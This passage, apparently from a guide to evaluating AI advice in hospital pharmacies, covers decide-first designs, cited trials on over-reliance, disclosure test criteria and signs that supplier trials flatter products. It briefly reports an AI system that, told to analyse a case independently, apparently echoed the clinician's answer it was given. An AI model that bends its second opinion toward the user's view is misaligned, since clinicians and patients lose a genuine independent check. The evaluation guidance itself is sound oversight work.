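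Participants found these designs more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. The effect also doesn't appear in every experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment on predicting re-arrest that found no clear difference in accuracy between people who decided before seeing the advice and people who saw it immediately.

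According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, deciding first could help because early advice may stop people from thinking of alternatives. The paper suggests that people note their own judgement and at least one other possibility before they see the advice. A pharmacist, for example, might type "dose too high?" before opening the reply.

Everett and colleagues' trial shows that having users answer before they see the AI's opinion can have drawbacks. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and clinicians' answers without AI scored 75%. The two AI groups didn't differ significantly overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case. The AI was very good at these cases, so there was little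 over-reliance to prevent, and resisting its advice was more likely to lower scores.

Their system also received the clinician's answer along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggest that the clinician's answer influenced it. A hospital that asks pharmacists to decide first should therefore keep their answers out of the prompt, because the system's second opinion may otherwise partly repeat them.

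An extra minute and a half would more than double the time a pharmacist spends on a prescription. It makes more sense to require a first answer only for high-risk drug combinations, and to test whether staff start typing meaningless text to get past the box.

### Passing or failing each disclosure

The hospital should fix its thresholds before the trial. The ones below are suggestions.

| Disclosure | It is true if... | Users understand it if... | It helps if... |
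|---|---|---|---|
| Version | the record matches the server for every sampled answer | they don't take the installation date for the date of the medical knowledge | safety staff can find every answer from a faulty version |
| Instructions | the text matches the prompt the software sent | 9 in 10 can name the supplier's interest | they choose the supplier's brand no more often than when the sales instruction is absent |
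| Sources | a cited passage supports every dose | 9 in 10 can find the sentence with the limit | they reject more wrong doses and few extra right ones |
| Confidence | it matches measured accuracy on new questions | 9 in 10 can explain the figure | the total cost of mistakes falls |
| Explanation | it mentions 95% of the planted influences that changed an answer | 9 in 10 can say what would change the answer | they reject more wrong advice than with the answer alone |

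The trial should include only accurate disclosures. If one doesn't help pharmacists, it may still belong in the log, where safety staff and auditors can use it.

A buyer who reads a supplier's own trial should look for signs that it flatters the product:

- It reports trust, satisfaction or overall agreement, but not what people did with wrong advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.
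- None of the advice was wrong, or far more of it was than in normal use.
- The errors were obvious ones, such as an impossible dose, and not the kind the assistant really makes.
- It compares users only with people working alone. The average AI system in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses would pass that test.
- Participants had unlimited time, or learned the right answer after each case.
- The supplier chose the main measure, or decided whom to exclude, after seeing the results.
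- The model or system prompt has changed since the trial.
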